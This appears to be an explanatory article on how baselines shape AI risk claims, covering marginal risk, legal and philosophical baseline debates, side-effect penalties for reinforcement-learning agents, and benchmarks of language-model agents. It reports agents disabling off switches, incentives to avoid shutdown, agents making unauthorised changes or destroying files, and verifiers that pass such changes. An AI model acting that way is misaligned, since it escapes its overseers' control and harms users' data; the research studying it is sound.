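# How the choice of baseline shapes claims about AI risk and safety

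## What a baseline is and how it can change a conclusion

A baseline is the situation against which someone compares an action, a system or a policy. Any claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a company or a law makes the world safer or more dangerous relies on a baseline, often an unstated one. It may be the world as it was before, the world as it would be without the system, or the world as it would have become if events had continued on their course. These baselines can differ greatly, so people who agree on how dangerous the present is may still disagree about whether a particular product or law has made it more dangerous.

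An analyst can look up some baselines, such as last year's accident figures. Others describe situations that nobody observes, so an analyst can only estimate them, usually from a model of how other people would have behaved. Two examples are a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if someone had not taken some action, and a default trajectory, which is the course people expect events to take without the intervention under discussion.

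Absolute risk is the total chance or expected size of a harm, without comparison to a baseline. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a situation and a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence for estimating an absolute probability. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) start from a similar difficulty in ordinary organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody can check either the old process or the new system against correct answers. The outcomes may come late or never, checking may be too expensive, and people may have accepted the old process as safe by convention, without measuring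 it. It may still be possible to compare the two. European transport regulation includes a comparative principle called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

The drawback is that readers can't infer the level from a difference alone. A rise of 0.2 percentage points could start from 3% or from 30%.

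### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a serious harm, such as a very large cyberattack, has a 1.0% chance of happening in any year in a world without AI. Last year, when AI models were widely used and defences were weak, the chance was 3.5%. Defences have since improved, and the chance is now 3.0% with rivals' models on the market. A company then releases one more model, and the chance rises to 3.2%.

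| Baseline | Yearly chance in the comparison world | Yearly chance after the release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 1.0% | 3.2% | +2.2 points |
| Today, with rivals' models and current defences | 3.0% | 3.2% | +0.2 points |
| Last year | 3.5% | 3.2% | −0.3 points |

All of these differences are correct, and the absolute risk is 3.2% in each case. A critic can say that the risk is more than three times what it would be without AI. The company can reply that its model raises a risk that exists anyway by one-fifteenth, and a government minister can add that the country is safer than it was a year ago.

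Only the step from 3.0% to 3.2% shows what the release adds, since nothing else changes in it. The 2.2 points are the combined effect of all AI, including this model. The fall of 0.3 points is the net result of two largely unrelated changes, a 0.5-point drop from improvements since last year and a 0.2-point rise from the release. A company that advertised the fall as its own achievement would be taking credit for improvements that other people made.

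The most useful figure depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to publish this one model has good reason to use the 0.2. A legislature deciding whether the overall risk from the AI industry is tolerable would find the 2.2 points or the full 3.2% more useful, and a defence ministry reviewing last year's spending would want the 0.5.

### Kinds of baseline

Six kinds of baseline turn up repeatedly in arguments about AI.

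- A fixed past date. An assessor compares a model with the tools that people had in, say, 2023, and keeps that year as the reference however much the world changes afterwards.
- The previous step. Here the comparison is with the situation just before the latest change, such as the company's own preceding model. The reference point moves forward with every step.
- The actor doing nothing. This is the world in which a machine stayed idle or a company stayed out of the market. It sounds like the most neutral choice, but someone still has to work out what everybody else would have done in the meantime.
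- The competitor's product. The question becomes whether a model lets people do anything harmful that a rival's model does not already let them do.
- The extrapolated trend. In the invented example, a straight line from last year's 3.5% through today's 3.0% leads to 2.5% next year. Against that line, a world that stays at 3.2% is 0.7 points worse than expected.
- The continuation of present policy. Analysts of a proposed law compare it with what companies, courts and regulators would do under the rules already in force. If most companies already do what the law would require, both its costs and its benefits shrink.

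AI developers have argued most about whether the baseline should be a fixed date or a competitor's product. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two options. A pre-AI baseline is a comparison world without modern AI models, often one limited to 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Two companies can therefore both report a "low marginal risk" and mean quite different things.

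Fixed and moving baselines both have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that a fixed historical baseline is consistent and clear. But a developer that keeps to one may fall behind rivals that take fewer precautions, and the baseline doesn't account for threats that grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. A baseline that moves with the market avoids these problems but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep," in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, compound into a large one.

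In the invented example, suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.5 points to the risk already present. Ten models that each add 0.2 points would all pass, and together they would raise the yearly chance from 3.0% to 5.0%. Now suppose the rule instead sets a ceiling of 2.5 points above the risk in a world without AI, which is 3.5%. The first two models pass, but the third fails because it would bring the chance to 3.6%. The ceiling stops the climb, but the third developer may well resent it, since its model is no more dangerous than the first two and fails only because it came later.

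### Disputes of fact and disputes about the right comparison

When people argue about baselines, they conflate a factual question (what would have happened otherwise) with a normative one (which comparison is right for the decision).

A company might want to loosen the safeguards on its model because a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker ones. It claims that the change would make almost no difference to, for example, the chance that a terrorist gets help with a biological weapon. Someone could dispute this claim on purely factual grounds. Williams and colleagues point out that companies find it hard to assess the capabilities of even their own models, that rivals' public statements may exaggerate performance, and that some of a rival's safeguards may be invisible from outside. The terrorist may also never have heard of the rival's model, and may use the company's more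 famous one instead. Better evidence could in principle settle each of these points, and if it supported the company, the objection would fail.

No amount of evidence would resolve other objections. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had provided full protection, because exposure at the other four mines would have been enough. Compared with a world in which only that company behaved well, its marginal contribution is zero. Some courts would still hold every company liable. They can agree with the companies about what would have happened without letting that comparison decide the case. Philosophers call a closely related problem preemption, and it causes difficulties for formal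 definitions of harm. The brief makes a similar point about aviation, where it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor has killed more passengers.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a blunter version of the normative objection. It describes marginal risk as an excuse to go on building dangerous systems, and asks readers to imagine a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The discussion below the post shows how easily the two disputes get mixed up. One participant reasons that, with only three to ten leading AI developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be at least a tenth to a third of the total. Another disagrees, giving the example of three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause the disaster.

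The reply is right about the arithmetic. With three such developers, each with an 80% chance of causing the disaster, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With two it is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Removing one developer therefore lowers the total by about three percentage points, so its marginal risk is about a thirtieth of the total. When risks overlap like this, each developer's marginal contribution can be small even though the disaster is nearly certain. But the calculation doesn't settle the normative question of whether to judge a developer by the three points its withdrawal would remove or by its own 80% risk. Someone who thinks no company may run that large a risk of catastrophe, whatever others are doing, will use the 80%.

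### Older debates in law and philosophy

American constitutional lawyers were arguing about baselines long before AI companies existed. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and over the next three decades it struck down other laws that protected workers, including minimum-wage laws. Cass Sunstein's 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy" traced the Court's error to its baseline, whereas many lawyers have seen the error as judicial activism. As Bernstein (2003) summarizes the argument in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Sunstein held that the justices mistook the market order of the common law for a part of nature and measured every new law as a departure from it.

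Minimum wages show what turns on this. On the Court's view as Sunstein described it, a government that left wages alone was doing nothing, and a government that set a minimum was taking money from employers to give to others. An essay in the Boston Review sets out the answer that President Roosevelt's New Deal reformers gave in the 1930s. Market wages already depend on the law of property, contract and tort, which the state makes and enforces. Leaving them alone is therefore also a policy. The essay does not conclude that minimum wages are wise, or that markets are bad. Its conclusion is that one should judge the existing rules and the proposed ones alike by their consequences, without giving the existing rules a head start because they happen to be there. (Psychologists study a related preference as status quo bias, and philosophers have devised a "reversal test" to detect it.)

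Bernstein disputes this history, arguing that the justices did not regard the common law as natural, did not set out to preserve an existing distribution of wealth, and did not later abandon *Lochner* because they had discovered a mistake about baselines. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) grants that "Lochner's Legacy" was not a work of legal history and welcomes Bernstein's article as a valuable addition, but maintains that the Court did use common-law baselines to question legislation. Whoever is right about the judges, "no intervention" still describes one set of rules, and calling it the baseline does not make it neutral.

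Robert Nozick used a baseline to tell threats from offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that this is difficult because both have the form "I will do this if, and only if, you do that." "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from the seller of a life-saving drug. To tell them apart, we compare the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline, which is what would normally happen. A robber's victim who keeps the money gets hurt, which does not normally happen to people who keep their money, so the proposal is a threat. A travel agent's customer who declines to pay goes without a holiday, as they normally would, so the agent has made an offer.

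In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Nozick described this baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The phrase is ambiguous, as he showed with the case of a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, which is a beating, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is no beating at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient would prefer.

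Later writers objected to this in different ways. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to settle every case, including those where the two baselines agree. The trouble, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can prefer almost anything. Employees would like to be paid without working, so on Gorr's account, telling them they will lose their jobs if they shirk would seem to be a coercive threat. Alan Wertheimer made the baseline explicitly moral, so that a threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events can change. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they were the week before, but has only made them a worse offer.

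Nozick's phrase is ambiguous in much the same way when applied to AI. A company that points to the unsafe models its rivals will release anyway is using a predictive baseline, while a critic who replies that the rivals ought not to release them either is using a moral one. In the invented example, the critic would start from a figure below 3.0%.

David Zimmerman considered cases in which people helped create the baseline their actions are judged against. Suppose a destitute person on an island accepts work for very low pay, which is better than having nothing, but the employer has been preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman held that the job offer should be compared with the situation the worker would face without that interference, and that relative to that situation it may be coercive. Similarly, suppose the rivals in the invented example rushed out their models because the company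 had released an earlier one. The company would then have caused part of the 3.0%, and an assessor who followed Zimmerman would subtract that part before working out how much the new release adds.

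## Side-effect penalties for AI agents

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually learns the behaviour that earns the most reward.

A reward for a task usually leaves out almost everything else in the environment. Suppose a robot earns points for carrying a box across a room as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot earns slightly more by knocking it over than by going around it. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but that wouldn't protect the lamps, pets and papers in the house. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything.

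From about 2017, several researchers tried to avoid the list by penalising the agent for changing its surroundings at all, whatever the change. A change is a difference from something, so every such proposal needed a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper they revised in 2019, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

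r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

The first term is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s. In the penalty, s is the state the action leads to, s′ is the baseline state, and the deviation measure d is how far apart the two are. The factor β sets how much impact matters relative to the task. With a sensible β, an agent told to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it will walk round the vase, because the detour reduces its task reward only slightly.

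Separating s′ from d made it possible to trace each kind of bad behaviour to one choice or the other.

### Three baselines

The obvious choice for s′ is the starting state. This works when only the agent changes the environment. To show what goes wrong otherwise, Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions. A hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person has eaten, however, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent is penalised for something the person did. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

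The inaction baseline removes the problem. Here s′ is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing since it started. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so letting them eat costs nothing. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed a version of this in 2017, in "Low impact artificial intelligences", where the comparison was with a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues instead imagined an agent that was present but always chose to do nothing. The two are slightly different, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out, because the mere presence of an agent can affect its surroundings. (An idle robot in a doorway still blocks the door.)

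Another version of the example replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. The vase will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The baseline is the world where the agent did nothing, in which the vase breaks. Rescuing the vase therefore makes the world differ from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for that difference at every step until the episode ends. After collecting the reward, the agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which researchers call offsetting.

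*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own earlier effects. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. If the agent rescued a vase five steps ago, the vase is safe in the baseline too, so the agent no longer gains by putting it back in danger.

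In this example trace, the episode lasts 20 steps, as in the original environment, but the timings and the crude deviation measure, d, are invented. The value of d is 1 when the vase's condition (intact or broken) differs from the baseline, and 0 otherwise. For the stepwise baseline, d compares how the vase would end up if the agent did nothing more. Left alone, the vase would break at step 4. Instead, the agent takes it off the belt at step 1 and puts it back at step 6, and it breaks at step 8.

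| Step | Event | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent takes the vase off and collects its reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2–3 | Agent walks round to the other side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–5 | Left alone, the vase would now be in pieces | 0 | 1 per step | 0 |
| 6 | Agent puts the vase back | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Vase travels along the belt | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8–20 | Vase lies broken | 1 per step | 0 | 0 |
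| **Total if the agent puts it back** | | **13** | **4** | **2** |
| **Total if the agent leaves it off** | | **0** | **17** | **1** |

The task reward is the same either way, so the agent's choice depends on the penalties. With the inaction baseline, the agent's penalty is 13 points lower if it destroys the vase it just rescued. With the other two baselines, leaving the vase alone is the better choice. The starting-state baseline gives this result only because an intact vase happens to be both the original condition and the desired one, which was not true of the sushi. The stepwise baseline still penalizes the agent one point for the rescue, because saving a vase is as much a deviation as smashing one.

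Turner and colleagues interpret each of the three baselines as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that people have already arranged things well. One who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange them well, and one who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes will keep adjusting to what the agent does.

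### Looking ahead

The stepwise penalty at step 6 depends on a forecast. Immediately after the agent returns the vase to the belt, the vase is still intact, as it would have been if the agent had kept still. It breaks two steps later, but by then the baseline has been updated and also contains a vase about to fall off the belt. If the agent compared only present states, every entry in the stepwise column would be zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one ending to the other.

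The remedy is to run two simulations, called inaction rollouts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. The agent does nothing in either simulation. Any difference that appears later counts against the action that caused it. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single later moment, which misses effects that come after it. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, giving more distant steps less weight.

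Rollouts need a model that can predict what the environment will do, and the experiments used a perfect one. Rollouts also make the odd assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but cannot count on landing properly, because in the simulation it takes no further action after leaving the ground. They suggest simulating the agent's actual plan instead.

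### Measuring the deviation

The deviation measures are based on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y by the best available route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. Setting γ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which measures only whether the agent can get there at all.

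The simplest measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), or how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The penalty measures how much harder each state x is to reach from the agent's current state than from the baseline state, and averages these losses over all |S| states. A state that is easier to reach counts as a loss of zero.

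One test of these penalties uses a box that blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box down wedges it permanently in a corner. Pushing it right takes slightly longer and is also technically irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the wrong side of it. The unreachability penalty is at its maximum for both moves. The relative reachability penalty is larger for the downward push, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.

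Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, generalises the idea from states to goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could do on each. The penalty is the difference between its prospects after the action and its prospects after doing nothing:

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ is the best total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The sum is then scaled so that the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers intended. In small tests, five random goals were enough.

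The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gains as well as losses. Penalizing gains matters if doing nothing leads to shutdown. An agent that disables its off switch can then pursue every auxiliary goal better than in the baseline, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, which are boards of squares. The boards were small enough for the agents to use tabular Q-learning, a method that uses experience to fill in a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour, and 0 means the behaviour the test was designed to expose. For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, so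 a score of 0 is unlikely to be due to a poor choice of β.

| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | 0.8 | Relative reachability and attainable utility interfere | All near 1 | All near 1 |
| Vase belt | 0.98 | All do well | Most versions offset | All do well |
| Box | 0 | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails | Only unreachability fails |

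Only the box task needed a penalty. On both belts, agents with no penalty already behaved well, because they had no reason to touch the sushi or to put the vase back. The safety penalty caused the bad behaviour, and combining it with an unsuitable baseline lowered the score from 0.8 or 0.98 to 0.

With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty passed the sushi test only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

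There was one real exception to the failure of the inaction baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability, counting only losses, did not lead to offsetting. From a world with the vase safely off the belt, the agent can still get to every state it could reach from the world with the broken vase, simply by putting it back and waiting. Nothing is lost, so the rescue incurs no penalty and there is nothing to offset. The price is that this version ignores every reversible change, however inconvenient. It also depends on counting only losses: when gains counted too, the same measure failed, because an intact vase is an option that the baseline world no longer has. Undiscounted unreachability passed the vase test in the same way but still wedged the box in the corner. (Discounted attainable utility, counting only losses, avoided offsetting some of the time, which the paper puts down to the learning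 process not having settled.)

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds, changing one part of their method at a time. The full method, which uses a stepwise baseline, passed all five. With an inaction baseline instead, it failed only the vase belt. With a starting-state baseline, it failed a test of interference and a test in which the agent could disable its own off switch. The off-switch result conflicts with that of Krakovna and colleagues, who found that agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone.

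By 2019, the stepwise inaction baseline looked like the best of the three, but Krakovna and colleagues cautioned that passing these tests was a bare minimum.

### The car and the door

Their own paper already included one weakness. When an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment means leaving the road and crashing, so the baseline includes a crash. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the spill adds nothing to the damage from a crash. The mistake is to assume that an idle agent is harmless, which is true of a cleaning robot but not of anything that needs continuous control.

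Lindner and colleagues note that going back to the original inaction baseline does not necessarily help. If the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash. A better baseline might be "keep following the road", but then someone has to specify a safe default for each task, such as driving or flying, and the method loses the generality that made it attractive. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another candidate, from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy. The agent may hand over to a human at any step, and the baseline is how well things would go if it always did. For the car, that would mean a comparison with a human driver instead of no driver, although this baseline is used to judge performance and does not measure changes to the surroundings.

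The second example, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), concerns an agent that has to go to a shop. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the breakage. It receives this penalty whether or not it later shuts the door. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leaves the door open, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. Walking away therefore adds no further penalty, while closing the door takes effort and does not cancel the earlier one.

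The inaction baseline handles this case properly. If the agent had never moved, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would be intact, so the agent does best by closing the door behind it. Because of this example, the 2020 paper recommended measuring from the start of the episode, although several of the same researchers had favoured the stepwise version a year earlier.

Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt are both offsetting, because in each case the agent reverses something it did. Lindner and colleagues argue that the two differ in the purpose of the original act. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, and nobody wanted the other effects of opening it, whereas it rescued the vase to keep it intact. The inaction baseline encourages both reversals and the stepwise baseline encourages neither, so they conclude that the field needs a new baseline that can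 distinguish them.

Their suggestion is to use a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. If the task is to reach a particular goal state, the graph shows what follows from reaching it, and the agent must leave those consequences alone while remaining free to tidy up everything else. They admit that this leaves out tasks with no distinct goal state, where reward builds up gradually. It also requires somebody to have the graph. (Formal definitions of harm in causal models need a default of their own.)

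Lindner and colleagues raise a further difficulty that no choice of baseline would fix. In a chaotic environment, any movement eventually changes the details of the weather, so every action leads to a world very different from the one where the agent kept still. A large penalty weight β then stops the agent from doing anything, while a small one fails to distinguish a shifted breeze from a hurricane. Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories, which would average out such accidents. As far as Lindner and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had turned that suggestion into a working method.

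### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The 2020 paper also proposed a new way to derive the penalty. Side effects matter, on its account, because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that breaks the vase can't later put flowers in it. So at each step the agent receives an extra reward for how well it could carry out an unknown future task from its current state:

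r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability that the agent is given task i, and it is the same for every task. Vᵢ(s) is higher the fewer steps task i would take from state s. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and smaller before it.

Without a baseline, this reward again gives the agent an incentive to interfere. In a two-state world that drifts irreversibly from A to B unless the agent holds it at A, both states are reachable from A but only B is reachable from B. An agent that earns reward for keeping its options open will hold the world at A, just as it would take the sushi from the diner. With a discount factor of 0.99, it holds the world at A unless tasks ending in B are at least 100 times as likely as tasks ending in A.

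To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have reached that task's goal, so it gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability measured from the inaction baseline.

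The answer is less clear in environments with an element of chance. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%, so it needs to know which case it is in. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but the paper gives no method for doing this outside a simulator.

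The experiments compared the future-task reward with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. With exact calculation, the future-task reward with a baseline produced no interference on the sushi belt and no side effects in three other gridworlds. The simpler reward failed wherever the task required something irreversible, such as collecting coins that then vanish. Exact calculation ran out of memory in the largest environment, which had three coins and three boxes. A neural-network approximation handled that environment and averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. On the sushi belt, the approximation interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

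Because the reference agent does nothing from the start, the rescued vase is in danger again. The paper proposed protecting it through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact instead of once for lifting it off the belt. In the trace above, a reward of 2 per step would outweigh the penalty of 1.

Lindner and colleagues found three drawbacks in this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue the rewarded states even when doing so causes damage. Many tasks have no point of completion after which the rewards could begin. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

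### Larger environments

All of these experiments used small, simple boards. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. A small disturbance can spread for a long time. Wainwright and Eckersley judged that relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before either method could be used in such a large and changeable environment.

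*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested an attainable utility penalty on an agent whose task was to create or remove certain cells on a board. The side effects were disturbances to fragile green patterns that the agent's reward did not cover. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network trained to compress the agent's view of the board into one number. The paper compared the penalized agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

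| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Adding cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Adding cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Adding cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

They also tried a plain penalty for any difference from the starting state. In the three tasks where little moved by itself, it limited side effects well, in two cases better than attainable utility did, though the agents earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, agents with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. As the sushi belt example suggests, the starting state is a fair comparison only while the agent is the main source of change.

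The study used two baselines. During training, the penalty compared each action with doing nothing at that step. The side-effect score compared the green patterns at the end of an episode with how they would have developed if the agent had never acted. The stepwise penalty did reasonably well when scored against this inaction baseline, but the environment had no task like the vase belt, where the two baselines conflict.

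In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one of their gridworlds, a vat with a person inside stood in the agent's path. An agent with only a task reward broke the vat and freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, purely because the vat was in its way. Adding a side-effect penalty cut the rate to 0.3%, because the penalty counted the smashed vat as damage and gave no weight to the person inside. A further reward, based on imagining the other's situation, raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

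### Language-model agents

By 2026 the agents that most needed oversight were language models with access to people's email, calendars and files. Some older methods carried over to these agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a penalty modelled on attainable utility to them, and acknowledge that choosing the baseline action is difficult in some domains. But most recent work on side effects measures them without penalising them, and has largely stopped using inaction as the baseline.

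A user who asks an office assistant to move a meeting wants the calendar to differ from what it would have been otherwise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore compares the agent's changes with a list of the changes the user authorised, and counts everything outside the list, apart from routine bookkeeping, as collateral damage. If the user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, sending the reply is fine, but adding a comment to the linked internal ticket is a violation, even if the comment is helpful. In the terms of the older debate about threats and offers, this is closer to a moral baseline than to a predictive one, because it depends on what the agent was entitled to do. Nobody has to estimate what would have happened without the agent.

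The study tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although these two models completed similar shares of the tasks.

These figures depend heavily on which changes counted as authorised. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two with that subject. The list of authorised changes for these tasks was empty, so any change a model made before asking a question counted as a violation, even if it had guessed correctly. Models broke the rule in 38.8% of these runs, against 8.4% of the rest. Among successful runs, the share with unauthorised changes was 12.8% overall but only 4.1% without the ambiguous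 tasks. The method also measures whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful, so it would count a harmless extra comment as a violation but not an authorised change with terrible consequences.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, test for particular kinds of damage instead. In one task, the user wants a script that appends the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One agent met the requirement by emptying the source file. Across the benchmark, frontier agents including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of tasks correctly but only 37% without the specified damage. The 37% figure doesn't indicate how often agents avoid damage in everyday use, because the researchers reworded each task up to five times until a weaker agent both succeeded and caused harm, and kept only the cases where this worked.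 The result does show that stronger models often cause harm on tasks chosen because weaker ones did.

Measurements like these don't by themselves change how anyone trains an agent. Developers often use automatic checks of task success as rewards, and *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether two such sets of checks would catch an unrequested change, using correct solutions edited by hand. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, one task is to request money from each colleague who hasn't paid for a work dinner. A run that sent one of the requests twice still passed, because the checks matched requests to people without counting them. Three published training methods use rewards of this kind on a set of tasks that appears to include this one, and all three would give the run with the duplicate full reward. In WorkArena, agents fill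 in business forms. When the checker inspected the form only after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field.

Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the results don't show how often agents make such mistakes. He fixed the AppWorld fault by adding a line to count new records for each affected type of task, and the repaired checks rejected every duplicate. They still accepted an earlier run in which an agent, asked to add songs to a queue, had also started playing the music.

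## Definitions of harm and manipulation that rely on a default

A side-effect penalty counts changes to the surroundings, whether or not they leave anyone worse off. Harm is narrower because it concerns how well things go for somebody. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the definition philosophers discuss most, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. The baseline is the world in which the action did not happen.

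The account has trouble with failures to help. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by the definition Batman has harmed him, although Batman merely failed to give a present. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) counts such cases among the most serious challenges to the account.

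Preemption causes the opposite problem. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Neither event made him worse off, because the cannonball would have killed him without the heart attack, and he was already dead when it hit. So apparently nothing harmed him. (The asbestos mines mentioned earlier pose a similar puzzle.) The philosopher Ben Bradley, who devised this version, concluded that people should replace the notion of harm with others that avoid such problems.

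Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a drone that bombs a camp it takes for a rebel base, when the people inside are refugees whom the real rebels were about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, but few people would accept that the drone did them no harm. Autonomous systems lack the informal understanding that lets people handle such cases, so Beckers and colleagues argue that these systems need a formal definition.

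### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

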